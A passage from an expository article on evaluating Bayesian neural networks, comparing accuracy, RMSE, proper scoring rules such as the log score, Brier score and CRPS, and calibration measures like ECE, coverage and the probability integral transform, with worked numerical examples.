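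Which model is more useful depends on the question. The Gaussian model is better for estimating the average outcome at an input, but it underestimates how often an outcome will exceed the true average by more than 4. The true frequency is 0.17%. The Gaussian model's estimate is 0.003%, while the Laplace model's estimates range from about 0.16% to 0.41%, depending on the input.

The second example uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Each has a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. Deshpande and colleagues drew 100 training points from a sine wave with a noise variance of 0.1. Their first model had a periodic kernel, which suits a repeating curve, but they fixed its noise variance at 1.6, sixteen times the true value. The second had a squared-exponential kernel, a standard choice for smooth functions, and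 they fitted all its settings, including the noise variance, to the data.

On 10,000 test points, the periodic model recovered the wave and had an RMSE of 0.355. The other model missed the wave and predicted values near zero. Its RMSE was 0.737, but its log score was substantially higher than the periodic model's.

The reason is the spread of the predictions. For Gaussian predictions with the same variance v at every input, the log score is

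−½ log(2πv) − RMSE² / (2v)

The first term falls as the predictions become wider, and the second penalises errors relative to that width. For the periodic model, a variance of 1.6 gives a log score of −1.15 − 0.04 = −1.19. The wide spread lowers this score far more than the errors do. If the other model's variance matches its mean squared error of 0.54, its log score is −0.61 − 0.50 = −1.11. These figures are rough because the actual variances differ somewhat between inputs, but they explain why the model that missed the wave scores higher.

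The periodic model would be easy to repair. If its variance matched its own errors, the same formula would give it a score of about −0.38, far above both models' current scores. Someone who chose by log score alone would discard it because of one bad setting, even though its curve is accurate. Choosing by RMSE alone would keep the model, but the user might never notice that its 95% intervals extend about 2.5 units either side of the curve, when 0.7 would be enough.

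None of the models in the two examples is a neural network, and the researchers built in the faults that cause the reversals. The examples prove that the two scores can disagree, but they don't show that this happens often. Deshpande and colleagues answer that every real model is misspecified in some way, and that fitting every adjustable parameter doesn't remove the problem, as the linear regression shows.

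Milder disagreements occur with neural networks. On a small dataset of Boston house prices, the HMC study found that HMC had a slightly worse RMSE than two cheaper approximations but a much better log score. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, using a network with 22 million weights. A deep ensemble classified 76.9% of the test images correctly and a stochastic-gradient sampler 76.4%, but their log scores were −0.99 and −0.78. The geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to the correct labels was therefore about 0.37 for the ensemble and 0.46 for the sampler. The accuracies differ by only five images in a thousand, which could easily be chance, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either method.

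### Should accuracy be the criterion?

One reason to use accuracy is that many users only want the right label. Accuracy is also easy to compare, because an ordinary network, a BNN and a human expert can all label the same images, whether or not they state any probabilities. A BNN takes more computation to train and run than an ordinary network, so it seems fair to ask whether its answers are right more often.

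Accuracy can also reveal serious failures. When the HMC study tested its networks on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, HMC was the worst of the methods compared. On heavily corrupted images, even a single ordinary network was more accurate. Testing HMC only on clean images, or checking only how closely it followed Bayes' rule, would not have revealed this.

Critics reply that accuracy does not measure the main improvement a BNN is supposed to make, which is better probabilities. If a BNN correctly lowers the probability of its predicted class from 0.99 to 0.70, its accuracy stays the same because the predicted class has not changed. Arbel and colleagues find that BNNs have improved calibration much more consistently than accuracy or squared error, on which they have sometimes done worse than an ordinary network.

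Selecting models by accuracy can make their uncertainty estimates worse. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) compared the usual Gaussian prior with heavy-tailed priors, which allow a few very large weights. On handwritten digits, the heavy-tailed priors gave fewer errors and better log scores in almost every setting, but worse calibration when the digits were rotated. On images of clothing, calibration improved as well. The researchers recommend heavy-tailed priors for this type of network because they improved accuracy and log score, but someone who mainly needs reliable probabilities for rotated digits could reasonably choose the Gaussian prior.

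Critics of accuracy also risk choosing the test to suit the method if they drop accuracy because BNNs do poorly on it and keep calibration because BNNs do well. Researchers can avoid this by deciding what the predictions are for before comparing the models. Deshpande and colleagues similarly advise stating the goal, committing to it, and choosing a score that matches.

By that standard, accuracy is the right measure when the software always acts on the most probable label, all mistakes are equally bad, and each label is about as common in the test set as it will be in use. Sorting a photo archive comes close to meeting these conditions. Accuracy is not enough if the software can decline to answer, or if some mistakes are worse than others.

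Suppose a clinic tests 100 patients, 12 of whom are ill, and missing an illness does four times as much harm as an unnecessary referral. Referring a patient is then better whenever the risk exceeds 0.20. Model A gives a risk of 0.30 to 30 patients, 9 of whom are ill, and 0.04 to the other 70, 3 of whom are ill. Model B gives all 100 patients a risk of 0.12. Neither gives anyone a risk above 0.5, so both label every patient healthy and have an accuracy of 88%. But with A the clinic refers 30 patients, including 9 of the 12 who are ill, while with B it refers nobody. Counting an unnecessary referral as 1 and a missed illness as 4, the total harm is 33 with A and 48 with B.

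RMSE is the right measure when only the mean will be used and the harm from an error grows with the square of its size. A BNN can achieve a good RMSE with relatively few sampled networks. Sommer and Rügamer point out that estimating a mean takes fewer samples than accurately estimating the probability of an extreme outcome, so a model with an excellent RMSE may still be unreliable for planning against floods or power cuts.

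## Scoring a whole distribution against one outcome

To judge more than the mean or the most probable label, evaluators use scoring rules that compare the whole predictive distribution with the outcome, and they average the scores over the test set. The log score is the most common one for BNNs. Alternatives are the Brier score for labels and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for numbers. Higher is better for the log score, and lower is better for the other two. Many papers flip the sign of the log score and report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), so that lower is better there too.

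### Scores that reward honesty

Some plausible scoring formulas reward exaggerated forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7, and the score is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The forecaster expects an honest report to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but a report of 1 to score 0.70.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a score that statisticians have used to choose between models. It adds the predicted variance to the squared error, and lower values are better. Its expected value is lowest when the predicted variance is zero, however noisy the outcomes are, so a BNN could improve its score by reporting no uncertainty.

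A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect no other report to score better than the distribution they believe. It is strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse. This property also matters for neural networks, because if the outcomes come from a distribution Q, a model that predicts Q has the best expected score.

The log score is strictly proper, and for a yes-or-no event the proof takes a few lines. Let q be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the one reported. The expected score is

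q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p)

The slope is zero only where q(1 − p) = p(1 − q), which simplifies to p = q. It is positive below that point and negative above it, so the honest report gives the unique maximum. With q = 0.7, the expected score is −0.61 for a report of 0.7, −0.76 for 0.9, and minus infinity for 1.

Accuracy is also proper, and so is squared error if the point prediction is the predictive mean, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes. Neither is strictly proper, because accuracy depends only on the most probable class and squared error only on the mean.

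### Calculating the scores for a BNN

The evaluator computes the log score by averaging the sampled networks' probabilities for the observed outcome and then taking the logarithm. The three networks given the blurry photograph put the probability of dog at 0.08, 0.30 and 0.82, which average 0.40. If the animal is a dog, the log score is log 0.40 = −0.92. Taking the three logarithms first and then averaging gives −1.31. This is the average score of the individual networks, and it can never be higher than the score of the averaged prediction.

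The same steps work for numerical outcomes, with probability densities instead of probabilities. If the outcome is 3, the networks that predicted 2, 3 and 7 with a noise variance of 1 give it densities of 0.242, 0.399 and 0.0001. The average is 0.214, so the log score is −1.54. Replacing the mixture with one Gaussian of the same mean and variance would lower the score to −1.87.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the averaged prediction is 0.55 cat, 0.40 dog and 0.05 fox, and the correct label is dog, the score is 0.55² + (0.40 − 1)² + 0.05² = 0.665. When there are only two labels, many papers use just one of the two squared differences, which halves the score without changing any ranking.

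CRPS extends this idea to numbers. For any threshold z, the forecast gives a probability F(z) that the outcome y will be at most z. Once y is known, the correct answer is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. CRPS adds up the squared gaps over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

If the forecast has a finite mean, this equals

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, and without it the best forecast would be a single point.

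To estimate CRPS for a BNN, the evaluator repeatedly picks a sampled network at random and draws an outcome from its predicted distribution. Averages over these draws replace the expectations in the formula. It is important to draw outcomes because the networks' means alone leave out the noise. With means of 2, 3 and 7 and an outcome of 3, using only the means gives 1.667 − 1.111 = 0.556, while the exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians, which includes the noise, gives 1.988 − 1.344 = 0.644. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) describes a software package that implements this exact formula.

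CRPS has the same units as the outcome. For a point prediction, the second term is zero and CRPS equals the absolute error, so a BNN can be compared directly with an ordinary network. In this example, a point prediction of 4, the mean of the mixture, would have a CRPS of 1.

Random draws are less suitable for the log score because a list of draws has no density. Software can estimate one by smoothing the draws, but Jordan and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on the amount of smoothing when the outcome falls in a tail. In *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) recommend averaging the exact densities of the sampled models, as in the example above. This is usually possible for a BNN because each network outputs a distribution with a known formula.

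### Why proper scores disagree

Suppose two models each classify ten photographs with two possible labels. Model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.65 every time. Model B gives it 0.99 nine times and 0.001 once.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 100% | 90% |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.43 | −0.70 |
| Brier score, two-label form (lower is better) | 0.123 | 0.100 |

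A has the better accuracy and log score, and B has the better Brier score. B's scores depend almost entirely on its one mistake, a photograph where it gave the correct label a probability of 0.001. The logarithm of 0.001 is −6.9, nearly all of B's log total of −7.0. The same mistake adds 0.998 to B's Brier total, where no mistake can add more than 1. If B had given the correct label 0.02 instead, its log score would have been −0.40, better than A's, but its Brier score would have improved only from 0.100 to 0.096.

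More test data would not necessarily settle such a disagreement. Propriety guarantees that the true distribution comes first, but it doesn't determine the order of the others. Each rule has its own measure of how far a forecast is from the truth:

| Score | Expected loss compared with predicting the true distribution |
|---|---|
| Log score | Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average of log(true probability / predicted probability) |
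| Brier score | Sum of squared differences between predicted and true probabilities |
| CRPS | Squared difference between predicted and true cumulative distributions, integrated over all thresholds |

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 100 patients, and one model gives every patient a risk of 0.001 while another gives everyone 0.03. The first model has the smaller absolute error, 0.009 against 0.02, so it has the better expected Brier score. But its risk is ten times too low, while the second model's is only three times too high, and the second model has the better expected log score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) describes the same contrast for rare events, where the log score heavily penalises overconfidence and the Brier penalty depends only on the size of the difference.

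Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, gives an example for numerical outcomes. The outcomes come from a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two models have the correct mean, but one's standard deviation is too large by some factor and the other's is too small by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the expected scores are:

| Predicted standard deviation | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
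|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | −1.42 | 0.564 |
| 2 (too wide) | −1.74 | 0.656 |
| 0.5 (too narrow) | −2.23 | 0.610 |

The wide forecast scores better than the narrow one under the log score but worse under CRPS. The two tie under the spherical score, a third strictly proper rule. Du cautions that this doesn't mean any of the rules is biased towards wide or narrow forecasts in general. Still, a researcher comparing an overconfident BNN with an overcautious one could reach opposite conclusions depending on which strictly proper score they used.

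Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, regard disagreements between scores as unavoidable when every forecast is imperfect. BNN forecasts normally are, so a claim that one method gives better predictive distributions is incomplete without the name of the score.

### Large errors and overconfident networks

The scores differ most when an outcome is far from the prediction. For a forecast with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

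| Outcome | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | 0.23 |
| 6 | −18.92 | 5.44 |
| 12 | −72.92 | 11.44 |

For a standard normal forecast and an outcome y, the log score is −0.92 − y²/2, so the penalty grows with the square of the outcome's distance from the centre. The CRPS is approximately |y| − 0.56 far from the centre, so it grows linearly with that distance.

Overconfidence lowers the log score far more than it raises CRPS. The earlier formula for the log score of Gaussian predictions divides the squared error by twice the predicted variance, so a network that makes an error of 6 scores about −1,799 if it predicts a standard deviation of 0.1, and −18.92 if it predicts 1. For a large error d, CRPS is about |d| − 0.56σ, where σ is the predicted standard deviation. It is therefore 5.94 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 5.44 for 1, both close to the absolute error.

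One such case in a test set of 1,000 lowers the average log score by about 1.8, whereas predicting a standard deviation twice too large in all 1,000 cases would lower it by only 0.32. The large penalty is reasonable if the network really assigns almost no probability to outcomes that can happen, because users should know about that. But if someone mistyped the outcome, a single bad record could decide the ranking. Evaluators should therefore look at the worst few cases before trusting an average log score. Capping the penalty is not a good solution, because exaggeration beyond the cap would add no penalty and the rule would no longer be proper.

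Averaging over networks partly protects a BNN from the log score's penalty for confident errors. The average density is at least the density from any one network divided by the number of networks, S, so a BNN's log score can be at most log S below that of its best network for the outcome. In the mixture of networks that predicted 2, 3 and 7, an outcome of 7 is five standard deviations from the first prediction and four from the second. Separately, those two networks would score −13.4 and −8.9. The mixture scores −2.02 because the third network predicted 7. This is one way a BNN can get a much better log score than its individual networks, but it doesn't help when all the networks are confident and wrong about the same outcome.

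In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained six methods on repeated small samples of regression data. For an ordinary network that also predicted its own variance, the variance sometimes collapsed during training and produced extreme NLL values. CRPS varied less between repetitions for every method, and the researchers made it their main score. But stability alone does not make CRPS the better choice, because part of the NLL's instability came from a real fault in the predictions.

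### Units, repeated values and the missing zero

A log density depends on the units of the outcome. If we convert a model's length forecast from metres to centimetres, the same probability spreads over 100 times as many units. Every density is then 100 times lower, and the log score falls by log 100, or 4.61, even though the forecast is the same. Densities can also exceed 1, so a log score can be positive, but this has no special meaning.

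The conversion shifts all models' scores by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But scores from different papers may not be comparable, because researchers often rescale the outcomes to have a standard deviation of 1 before training, and only some convert the results back before scoring. For house prices with a standard deviation of 9 (in thousands of dollars), that choice alone changes the log score by 2.2, which is larger than many differences between methods.

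CRPS also changes with the units, but only in proportion, so it is 100 times larger in centimetres than in metres. A nonlinear change, such as predicting the logarithm of a price instead of the price, can reverse a CRPS ranking. Du shows that differences between models' log scores stay the same under any smooth, reversible transformation.

Another problem is that the log score can grow without limit when a model with a continuous density predicts data that take only certain values. Suppose people's answers are whole numbers from 1 to 5, each equally common, and a model puts a Gaussian spike containing 20% of the probability at each number. If each spike has a standard deviation of 0.001, the log score is 4.38. At 0.000001, it is 11.29. Each tenfold narrowing adds 2.30, although the model has learned nothing except that the answers are whole numbers. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem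 emerged in a 2005 competition on predictive uncertainty.

A model can exploit rounded measurements in the same way. Scoring the probability of each possible value, for example the probability between 2.5 and 3.5 for an answer of 3, prevents this. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the log score cannot exceed 0. CRPS also avoids the problem, because narrowing a spike that is already narrow hardly changes the cumulative distribution.

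Even with the right units and continuous data, a log score on its own does not show whether a model is good. A point prediction with zero error is perfect, but the best attainable log score depends on the noise:

expected log score = −(entropy of the true distribution) − (Kullback–Leibler divergence)

A perfect forecast has a divergence of zero, but its score still equals minus the entropy. Deshpande and colleagues point out that the entropy is the same for every model, so it cancels when comparing two models. But nobody knows its value for real data. Suppose a model scores −1.50 on outcomes with Gaussian noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best possible score is −1.42, so the model is nearly perfect. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the best possible score is −0.73, so the model could be much better.

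The Brier score and CRPS have a minimum of zero, but no model can reach it on average unless the outcomes are certain. For a 50:50 event, the best expected binary Brier score is 0.25. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best expected CRPS is 0.564.

A common response is to compare the model with a simple baseline, such as the overall distribution of past outcomes. Subtracting the baseline's score on the same test cases keeps the rule proper. Weather forecasters often also divide the improvement by the largest possible improvement, so that an ideal forecast scores 1 and the baseline scores 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Beating a baseline also shows only that the model has learned something, without measuring how much more it could learn.

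### The case for the log score

The main argument for the log score is that it depends only on the probability given to what happened, a property called locality. For numerical outcomes, under mild technical conditions, the log score and its rescaled or shifted versions are the only proper rules based solely on the density at the outcome.

The Brier score is not local when there are more than two labels. Suppose the labels are dog, cat and fox, a model gives dog a probability of 0.40, and the animal is a dog. The log score is −0.92 however the model divides the remaining 0.60. The Brier score is 0.54 if cat and fox get 0.30 each, and 0.72 if cat gets all 0.60. Defenders of locality see no reason why a score should depend on how the model divides probability among labels that didn't occur.

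Du argues that CRPS can give perverse results for forecasts with two peaks. Suppose forecast A has equal narrow peaks at −1 and 1, forecast B has equal narrow peaks at 0 and 2, and the outcome is 0. If each peak is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, A's density at 0 is almost zero, and B's is more than 100,000 times higher. Yet A has the better CRPS, 0.44 against 0.52, because 0 is the median of A.

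This doesn't contradict propriety, since B would still score better on average if the outcomes followed B. But it is awkward for BNNs, whose predictions can have several peaks.

If one model's log score is 0.1 higher than another's, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the outcomes is about 11% higher. The likelihood in Bayes' rule is a product of such probabilities, so the log score measures predictions on the same scale the BNN used to learn from its training data.

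### The case for CRPS

Supporters of CRPS argue that a forecast should get credit for probability it places near the outcome. Suppose two forecasts give the same density to the observed temperature of 20 degrees. One puts the rest of its probability between 18 and 22 degrees, and the other puts it near 40. Their log scores are identical, but the first has a better CRPS and is far more useful for setting the heating.

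Gneiting and Raftery consider this sensitivity to distance particularly desirable for forecasts with several peaks, but Du uses such a forecast to argue against it. The disagreement is about what a forecast is for. In Du's example, someone betting on the exact outcome would choose B, but someone whose losses grow with the forecast's distance from the outcome has less reason to. When the outcome is 0, draws from A are always about 1 away, while draws from B are either very close or about 2 away. Krüger and colleagues call the choice between locality and sensitivity to distance ultimately subjective.

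Averaging CRPS can give too much weight to cases that are much noisier than others. For a perfect Gaussian forecast, the expected CRPS is 0.564 times the standard deviation. If such forecasts of electricity demand have a standard deviation of 100 megawatts for a city and 1 megawatt for a village, the city is expected to contribute 100 times as much to the average. That is a problem if the two places matter equally, though not if every megawatt of error does. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a scaled version of CRPS that corrects for it. The log score doesn't have this problem, since predicting a standard deviation 10% too small lowers the expected score by the same amount in both places.

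### Choosing by the intended use

For yes-or-no events, the link between scores and decisions is exact. Suppose a user acts whenever the predicted probability exceeds a threshold set by the relative losses from the two possible mistakes. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a proper score amounts to a weighted total of the user's losses over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 101 at 0.01 and 4 at 0.5.

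The log score is therefore suitable when many users will act on small risks, such as a 1% chance that a bridge will fail. The Brier score is suitable when the thresholds are unknown and could be anywhere, or when some test labels are probably wrong, because no single label can dominate the score. Neither is ideal when there is one known threshold. The clinic that refers patients above a risk of 0.20 can instead add up the harm from its mistakes, as in the earlier comparison of two models. That total is a proper score but not a strictly proper one, because risks of 0.30 and 0.80 lead to the same referral.

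For numerical outcomes, CRPS is a natural choice when the harm from an error is roughly proportional to its size, and when users want a score in the outcome's own units, such as degrees or megawatts. The log score is better when it would be dangerous to treat a possible outcome as impossible, and Du recommends always including it. Reporting both is sensible, provided researchers name the main score in advance.

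Neither score is a good test of how well a model predicts extreme events. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any given distribution, there is another with almost the same expected score but a fundamentally different tail. So two river models could have nearly equal scores but disagree greatly about the worst floods. Giving more weight in the CRPS integral to thresholds above the flood level partly fixes this. Scoring only the days on which a flood occurred would not work, because a model that predicted a flood every day would score best.

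## Calibration and coverage

A proper score combines all aspects of a forecast's quality into one number. Calibration is narrower and easier to interpret. If a model is well calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days when the model gives rain a probability of 0.7. For numerical outcomes, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. The first practical reason Jospin and colleagues give for using BNNs is that these networks are better calibrated than ordinary ones.

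Calibration and coverage checks both compare a group of predictions with a group of outcomes, because a single outcome can't show whether a predicted probability of 0.7 was right. The result therefore depends on how the evaluator forms the groups.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

For labels, a BNN's confidence is the highest probability in its averaged prediction. The evaluator sorts the test cases into bins by confidence and calculates the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence. Suppose a model labels 100 photographs:

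| Confidence bin | Photographs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The expected calibration error here is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.08. Without bins, the gap would be 0.06, the difference between an average confidence of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.78. It is smaller because the underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the other two.

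*VOLTA* (2026) credits *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) with popularising both tools for neural networks. The 2017 paper found that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer classification errors. Its remedy, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a single constant before the softmax, with the constant fitted on held-out data. This takes so little compute that a fair comparison between a BNN and an ordinary network should include it. Otherwise, readers may credit the BNN with an improvement that temperature scaling alone could have provided.

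### Why calibration is not enough

If half of a set of photographs show cats and half show dogs, a model that always gives cat a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help distinguish the cats from the dogs.

A second model gives cat a probability of 0.9 on half of the photographs and 0.1 on the rest. The true frequencies in the two groups are 0.8 and 0.2, so the model is overconfident and its true calibration error is 0.10. But it separates most of the cats from the dogs. The Brier score, in its two-label form, ranks the models sensibly, and it splits into two parts:

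| | Calibration part | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The calibration part is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true frequency. The remaining uncertainty is the score the model would get if we replaced each predicted probability with the true frequency, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that every proper score can be split this way. ECE measures only miscalibration, so choosing a model by ECE alone would favour the one that always predicts 0.5.

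### Averages, subgroups and single inputs

A model can be calibrated overall even if its predictions are wrong for every subgroup. Suppose a clinic's model gives all 1,000 patients a disease risk of 0.20, but 10% of the 500 younger patients and 30% of the 500 older patients are ill. The overall rate is 20%, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but its risks are 0.10 too high for the younger patients and 0.10 too low for the older ones. If the clinic refers patients whose predicted risk exceeds 0.25, it refers none of the older patients, although their actual risk of 0.30 means it should refer all of them.

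An evaluator who suspects that calibration differs between age groups can draw a separate reliability diagram for each group. Under a stricter requirement called multicalibration, the model must be calibrated on many overlapping subgroups at once. But each subgroup has fewer test cases than the full test set, so its calibration estimates are noisier.

The strictest version of calibration requires the predicted probability to be correct at every input. An ordinary test set can't confirm this, because most inputs occur only once. Hoarau proposes an intermediate check that distinguishes predictions with the same average across networks but a different spread.

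The distinction between average calibration and calibration on particular kinds of input matters particularly for BNNs because people expect them to be less certain about unfamiliar inputs. If such inputs make up 2% of the test set, a model could be badly overconfident on all of them and its average calibration would hardly change.

### A perfect model with a poor ECE

ECE has a bias that makes well-calibrated models look miscalibrated. It takes absolute values, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a model's confidence is always very close to 0.8, it is right 80% of the time, and 1,000 test cases are sorted into 15 bins of about 67 each. The accuracy in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 67), or about 0.049. The average absolute deviation of a normal distribution is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the expected gap in each bin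 is about 0.04. The expected ECE is therefore also about 0.04, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

With M equally full bins, n test cases and accuracy p in every bin, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is roughly

√(2 M p(1 − p) / (πn))

| Test cases | Bins | Accuracy | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
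| 1,000 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Halving the bias by collecting more data takes four times as many test cases. The last row shows that the bias also depends on how hard the task is, so an ECE of 0.03 could be a bad result on an easy dataset and a very good one on a hard dataset.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem with realistic confidences. They took the distribution of confidences from an image classifier and simulated labels so that the model was perfectly calibrated. With 200 test cases and 15 bins of equal width, the estimated calibration error was still systematically large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which the measure is mainly used to identify.

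Binning can also hide errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors within a bin cancel. If half the predictions in a bin are 0.71 with a true frequency of 0.81, and the other half are 0.79 with a true frequency of 0.69, the average prediction and the average frequency are both 0.75. The bin then contributes nothing to ECE, although every prediction in it is off by 0.10. Using fewer bins reduces noise but increases this cancellation.

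Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that no method can estimate the true calibration error accurately for every possible distribution, however large the test set. Suppose all predictions are close to 0.5 but no two are identical. In one case, every label is a fair coin flip, so the squared calibration error is practically zero. In another, the true frequency is either 0 or 1 and varies from one prediction to the next, so the squared error is about 0.25. Because a test set contains only one label for each prediction, the two cases can look exactly the same. Any estimate must therefore be wrong by about 0.125 or more in at least one of them.

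The second case is far-fetched. Hoarau proves that ECE approaches the true error as the data and the number of bins grow, if the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction. But we can't fully verify this smoothness assumption from the test set.

### Top class or all classes

The usual ECE checks only the most probable label, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) points out. Suppose a model gives a group of photographs probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The top-class error is zero, but the probability of dog is three times the true frequency and the probability of fox is a third of it. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how far to trust the label "cat", but it could matter a great deal if the labels were diseases and a doctor had to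 decide which one to test for next.

Class-wise ECE repeats the calculation for each label separately. The most complete version groups cases by the entire list of probabilities, which soon leaves too few cases in each group as the number of labels grows. With probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible lists for three labels and 92,378 for ten, and few test sets could fill that many groups.

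### Better estimates of calibration error

The simplest improvement is to give every bin the same number of test cases instead of the same width. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduced the bias. They also recommend either estimating the bias in each bin and subtracting it, or using a "sweep" that adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. In a test with ten image classifiers, they used each measure to choose among three methods of correcting the probabilities. The standard ECE led to the best choice for three classifiers, and the sweep did for seven.

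Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number of bins that minimises their bound on the bias. This number grows with the cube root of the number of test cases, so eight times as much data justifies only twice as many bins. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an interval for the version of ECE that squares the gaps, which helps readers see when a difference between two models could be due to chance.

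Chatterjee and Barber estimate calibration error without bins. With labels coded as 0 and 1, they sort the test cases by predicted probability, subtract each prediction from its label, and average the products of neighbouring differences. If the model is calibrated, both the differences and the products average zero. If it predicts 0.9 where the true frequency is 0.8, the differences average −0.1 and the products average 0.01, the square of that gap. In simulations and on four sentiment classifiers, their estimates were closer than binned estimates to the true or best available value. The method can still miss errors that switch very rapidly between overprediction and underprediction as the predicted probability rises.

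Berta and colleagues define the calibration error as how much the best possible correction of the probabilities would improve a score. In the cats and dogs example, correcting 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16, so the squared calibration error is 0.01. Their method, V-ECE, learns a correction from part of the test set and measures the improvement on the rest. An imperfect correction improves the score less than the best one, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true error.

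One comparison of estimators used the predictions of real classifiers with simulated labels, so that the true error was known. For two labels, most methods that used the same cases for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for variants of V-ECE. V-ECE's typical estimate was 84% of the true error for two labels and 72% for more. Because it tends to be too low, it is better at showing that a model is miscalibrated than at showing that it isn't. The median true error of the two-label classifiers was 0.012, much smaller than the 0.04 that chance alone can produce with 1,000 test cases and 15 bins. Many published differences in ECE are probably too small to interpret without an estimate of this kind.

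### Coverage and width

For a numerical outcome, the evaluator can build a 95% prediction interval by drawing many outcomes from the sampled networks, including observation noise, and removing the lowest and highest 2.5%. If 88 of 100 test outcomes fall inside their intervals, the intervals are probably too narrow, since a perfectly calibrated model's measured coverage would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

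Coverage, like calibration for labels, doesn't show whether the predictions are informative. A model that gives the same interval every day, wide enough to contain 95% of all past temperatures, will have about the right coverage in a stable climate. Papers therefore often report the average width as well. If two models have equal coverage, the one with narrower intervals is better, but it's unclear which is better when one has 93% coverage and a width of 7 degrees and the other has 96% and a width of 9. Gneiting and Raftery describe a proper score that can rank such models. For a 95% interval, it adds the width to 40 times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. An interval from 16 to 24 degrees scores 8 if the outcome is inside it and 48 if the outcome is 25.

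Correct average coverage can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model predicts the average temperature perfectly, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm days and 3 degrees on stormy days, and half of the days are stormy. Intervals of ±4.93 degrees every day cover 95% of outcomes overall. They cover nearly all outcomes on calm days, when ±1.96 would be enough for 95% coverage, but only 90% on stormy days, when 95% coverage would require ±5.88. The average width wouldn't reveal this either, but calculating coverage separately for calm and stormy days would.

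### The probability integral transform

A 95% interval tests only one part of the predicted distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) tests all of it by recording where each outcome falls:

u = F(y)

As in CRPS, F(y) is the forecast's probability of a value no higher than y. For a BNN, it is the average of the sampled networks' probabilities. For the networks that predicted 2, 3 and 7 with a noise variance of 1, an outcome of 3 gives (0.84 + 0.50 + 0.00) / 3 = 0.45, so the outcome lies at the 45th percentile of the forecast.

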